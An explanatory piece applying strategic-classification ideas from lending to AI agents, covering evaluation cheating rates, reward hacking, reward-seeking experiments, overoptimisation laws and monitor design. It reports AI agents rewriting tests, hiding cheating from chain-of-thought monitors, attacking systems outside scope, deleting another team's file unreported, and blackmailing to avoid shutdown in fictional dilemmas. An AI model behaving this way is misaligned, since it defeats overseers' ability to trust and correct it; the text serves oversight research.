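Interviews also can't recover good applicants rejected at the first stage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable and the employer can interview 50. If the written applications no longer show who is suitable, the employer will interview only about five suitable people. A short supervised test for all 1,000 would help more than a longer interview for the 50, provided the employer can afford it and applicants can reasonably be expected to take it.

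## When the judged party is an AI agent

AI developers use automatic judges on their own models as well as on job applicants. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs, over many steps. To train a coding agent, a developer might give it thousands of programming tasks and score each attempt. This score is called the reward, and the training method, reinforcement learning, makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An overseer is a model that scores, monitors or approves another AI agent's actions, during training or in use.

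The concepts from lending carry over like this:

| | Loan applicant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Credit score | The agent's output, such as code, a report or a log of its actions |
| Outcome | Whether the borrower repays | Whether the agent really did the task |
| Favourable decision | A loan | Reward in training, approval in use |
| Gaming | Clearing a card balance for a week with a friend's money | Rewriting the tests so that broken code passes |
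| Improvement | Paying off the debt | Writing code that works |
| Manipulation cost | Money, effort and risk | A little computation, plus any penalty the developer adds |

Researchers have tested some consequences of this mapping on AI models. Others are only analogies, and a developer should put less weight on them.

### How often agents cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as any action that falls outside the task's scope or breaks the rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. All five models cheated in some runs. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for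 OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software in case it leaked the answer. The more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than the others.

AISI had set up one task incorrectly, leaving it with no permitted solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

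In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating on more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios.

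| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences at the top of the table mean little, since an agent that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. The large differences are harder to dismiss. AISI suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, and rates for Google's models alone run from 8% to 63%. The two sets of rates come from different tasks, so they don't show whether cheating fell between July and December.

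### Gaming with and without intent

A loan applicant games a rule on purpose. An agent can come to game one without any idea that the rule exists.

Training can lead an AI agent to game its tests without the agent ever choosing to. Suppose a coding agent passes 30% of its tests when it tries to solve the problem, and 90% when it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. At first it cheats in this way in one attempt in 100. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of cheating triple every round. After five rounds the agent cheats in 71% of attempts, and after eight in more than 98%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also favour behaviour that passes more often.

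Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow learned habits from what they call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. An agent that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may do this without considering what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking agent acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one case, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model considered this in its written reasoning and answered 4.

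Written reasoning doesn't always match what a model does, so Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by experiment. They took two copies of a model and trained the first on invented articles and textbooks, according to which graders reward one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. If *f* is one of the styles, then

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the leadership doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the leadership wants *f* and the grader doesn't).

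If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what graders reward affected whether it kept the promise much more in a late version than in an early one.

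As a check, they measured a model that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

These experiments show that a model can respond to a rule it has only read about, as strategic classification assumes people do. They don't show how strongly today's released agents respond to such rules, because o3 is an old model and the versions tested had no safety training.

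The distinction matters most when the overseer changes its rule. An agent with a narrow habit will keep using the old trick until further training removes it, and an overseer that knows the trick can look for it. A reward-seeking agent may change tactics as soon as it learns the new rule, and may behave well on any test it recognises.

### What sets agents apart from applicants

Manipulation can take an agent almost no effort. An applicant has to find money or a willing friend, but an agent that edits a test file only has to produce a few more lines of text. Like loan applicants who could add points for free, an agent may be limited only by its ability to find a trick and by whatever the developer blocks.

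An AI agent in training also finds tricks far more thoroughly than people do. It makes a huge number of attempts and receives a score for each one, so it can find weaknesses in a grader even if nobody has disclosed how the grader works.

Copies of an agent respond alike. A lender can correct for score inflation that is the same for everyone, and an overseer could do the same for identical agents if it knew how large the inflation was, but it has no honest copies for comparison. A trick that works for one copy will also work for all of them. Both points are analogies with lending.

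The developer can change the agent as well as the rule. This is a great advantage over a lender, which can't retrain its applicants to be honest. But if the developer adjusts the agent whenever an overseer reports a problem, the agent may learn to satisfy that overseer too.

Training that rewards an AI agent for cheating may also make it less trustworthy at unrelated tasks. In an Anthropic experiment that The Decoder reported, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined criminals. The effects may therefore be wider than when an applicant inflates a credit score, which leads to one wrong decision.

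### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known measurements of gaming in AI training date from 2022, when chatbots learned mainly from reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so an agent can learn to give answers that the model rates higher but people would like less.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the results. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the gold score. They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the agent writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

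The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the agent's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The gold score R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how much the agent gains at first, and β how quickly overoptimisation reduces that gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. Choosing from about 22,000 gives d = 3, and the gain falls to 0.75. The result is worse because the larger set contains more answers that the proxy scores too highly.

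Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. Larger agents gained less from training but did not exploit the proxy more.

Noise explains part of the gap between the two scores. If half of the variation in the proxy score is random error, on average only half of any gain in that score is real. But such simple noise would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after the extra length stops helping.

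Developers often subtract a penalty from an agent's reward for moving away from its starting point. In strategic classification, this is a manipulation cost. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, but warned that this may depend on the settings. By analogy with lending, the penalty may fail because it discourages honest improvement as much as gaming.

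Replacing the reward model during training should help more. Under some simplifying assumptions, using k reward models in succession adds βd log k to the gold score. This implies that with two reward models, the agent can move twice as far before the score peaks and gain twice as much. The formula can't hold for every k, because the possible gains would then be unlimited.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train an agent directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse, so a developer can't assume that removing one feature the agent exploits will stop the gaming. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law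 for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

### Training against a monitor of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An agent that is about to rewrite a test may state that plan in its reasoning, so an overseer can use the chain of thought as an extra feature when judging the agent.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported an experiment in which they used a monitor to read an agent's reasoning during training and lowered the agent's reward when the reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated but no longer wrote about its intention.

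The earlier example shows how this can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose the agent starts by cheating openly in 1% of attempts and silently in 0.1%. A monitor that gives no reward for open cheating soon eliminates open cheating. But silent cheating still passes 90% of the tests, so its odds relative to honest work triple every round. After seven rounds, the agent cheats silently in 69% of attempts. The monitor has delayed the problem by only about two rounds and can no longer detect the cheating.

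In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called written reasoning a useful but possibly fragile source of evidence, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Evidence from 2026 supports this caution. In AISI's tests, models that cheated often did not mention it in their reasoning. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

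Written reasoning can also become less informative without any gaming. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agent that doesn't need to write down a plan leaves less for an overseer to read, even if nobody has penalised it for what it wrote.

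### Held-out tests as secrecy

A developer can keep some tests out of training so that the agent doesn't learn them in advance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why a developer needs such tests. The researchers tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which, for example, an AI could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. One model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate to 15%. When the example responses also included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%.

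But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues note that such training is risky because it removes a warning sign but leaves most of the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues got a similar test score, and the best overall result on the audit, with a very different set of examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This took about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The result shows that training on material unlike the test can improve behaviour more broadly. However, they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

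Held-out tests can also miss misbehaviour. In its account of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic wrote that pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

A held-out test loses some of its value each time a developer acts on the result. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the best audit score. If half of the variation in these scores is luck, about half of the winner's lead over the average is also luck. Choosing among ten versions weakens the test much less than training on it would, but the developer should still check the winner with a second audit that wasn't used to choose it.

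### Checking outcomes

An overseer can also score what the agent achieved instead of how its work looks. This resembles using a causal feature, because the agent can then raise its score only by doing more of the task. For example, a developer could run finished code on new inputs, or check that a customer's refund reached the bank account.

An outcome check has to include any damage the agent did along the way. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, the agent did free up space, so an overseer that measured only free space would have approved its work. Outcome checks are also hardest to build where they would be most useful. AISI points to safety research as a field where success is hard to verify and a convincing but false result could do a lot of harm.

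Some tasks are beyond an agent's ability or have no honest solution. The agent can then get a favourable decision only by gaming, like a loan applicant who can't afford to improve. The overseer should therefore give some reward for an honest report of failure. Suppose success earns 1, the overseer catches 80% of cheating, and caught agents earn nothing. Cheating on an impossible task then earns 0.2 on average, so an honest report has to earn more than that. It shouldn't earn much more, or the agent will have little reason to attempt hard tasks.

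Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat by storing the tests where the agent can't edit them. Anthropic has been repairing or removing training tasks that reward misbehaviour. This is easier than making lying more difficult for an applicant, because the developer built the tasks and can inspect every attempt.

### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that it computes as it reads and writes. An overseer that can interpret these numbers has evidence beyond the agent's written reasoning. This evidence may be harder to fake, because an agent can leave a plan out of its text more easily than it can carry out the plan without representing it internally.

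*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn the numbers that make up a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. One model describes the numbers in words, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain information about what the numbers represent. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, because the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

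Developers already use such evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer uses activation probes to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. Further layers use AI reviewers and investigators before people respond. Anthropic also runs monitors based on internal activity, but Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

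Monitors that look for deceptive plans may work least well on gaming that training selected without any intent on the agent's part. If an agent habitually skips difficult tests and does not represent this as cheating, there is no deceptive plan to detect. AISI's models often described their cheating as permitted, and some may really have misunderstood the rules.

Internal activity is also hard to fake only while it doesn't affect the reward. Training adjusts the computations that produce this activity, so if an agent lost reward whenever a probe detected cheating, it could learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect. This is an inference from the results on written reasoning, and the experiments with internal monitors described above did not test it.

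### Keeping some monitors out of training

A developer can avoid this by using some monitors only for observation. Their findings never enter the reward, so training does not directly select for behaviour that evades them. The developer gives up a training signal so that it can still trust what these monitors find.

Avoiding training against a monitor is harder than it sounds, because a developer will naturally want to act when the monitor finds cheating. If the developer retrains the agent repeatedly until the monitor finds nothing, it is still training against the monitor, only more slowly. It would do better to find and fix the cause, such as a task that rewards cheating, and then use a different monitor to check whether the cheating has stopped.

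The separation also does not fully protect against an agent that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues include monitors that watch a released model among the graders whose approval it might seek. Their test models learned about graders from invented articles. A reward-seeking agent could similarly learn about a monitor from a published article and behave differently when it expects the monitor to be watching.

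AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Developers therefore need to keep testing their monitors, for example by checking how many known cases of cheating each one still catches.

### Whether the theorems transfer

Most theorems about strategic classification assume that people know what they want, calculate their best response and always need the same effort to make a given change. An AI agent may fit none of these assumptions. An agent with a narrow habit doesn't respond to a new rule until training changes the habit. The effort a trick takes can also change, since training may need thousands of attempts to find it but can then repeat it with almost no effort. In the loan example, the equivalent would be applicants who can add 20 points one month and 60 the next.

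Even measurements on AI models may not apply to more capable ones. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for agents that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied were too weak to do. This warning matters more now that Højmark and colleagues have found models that act on beliefs about their graders.

Some conclusions need much weaker assumptions. If gaming can produce everything the overseer would see from honest work, no scoring rule can distinguish the two, whether the agent planned the gaming or training selected it. The overseer then needs different evidence. Rewarding a feature that isn't the real goal will also favour any behaviour that raises the feature more easily than honest work does. The silent-cheating example depends only on this kind of selection, not on the agent being rational.

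Results that give an exact correction, such as the lender's cutoff of 80, are much less likely to transfer. To correct an agent's scores this way, a developer would have to measure the inflation again after every training run, using outcomes the agent could not fake.
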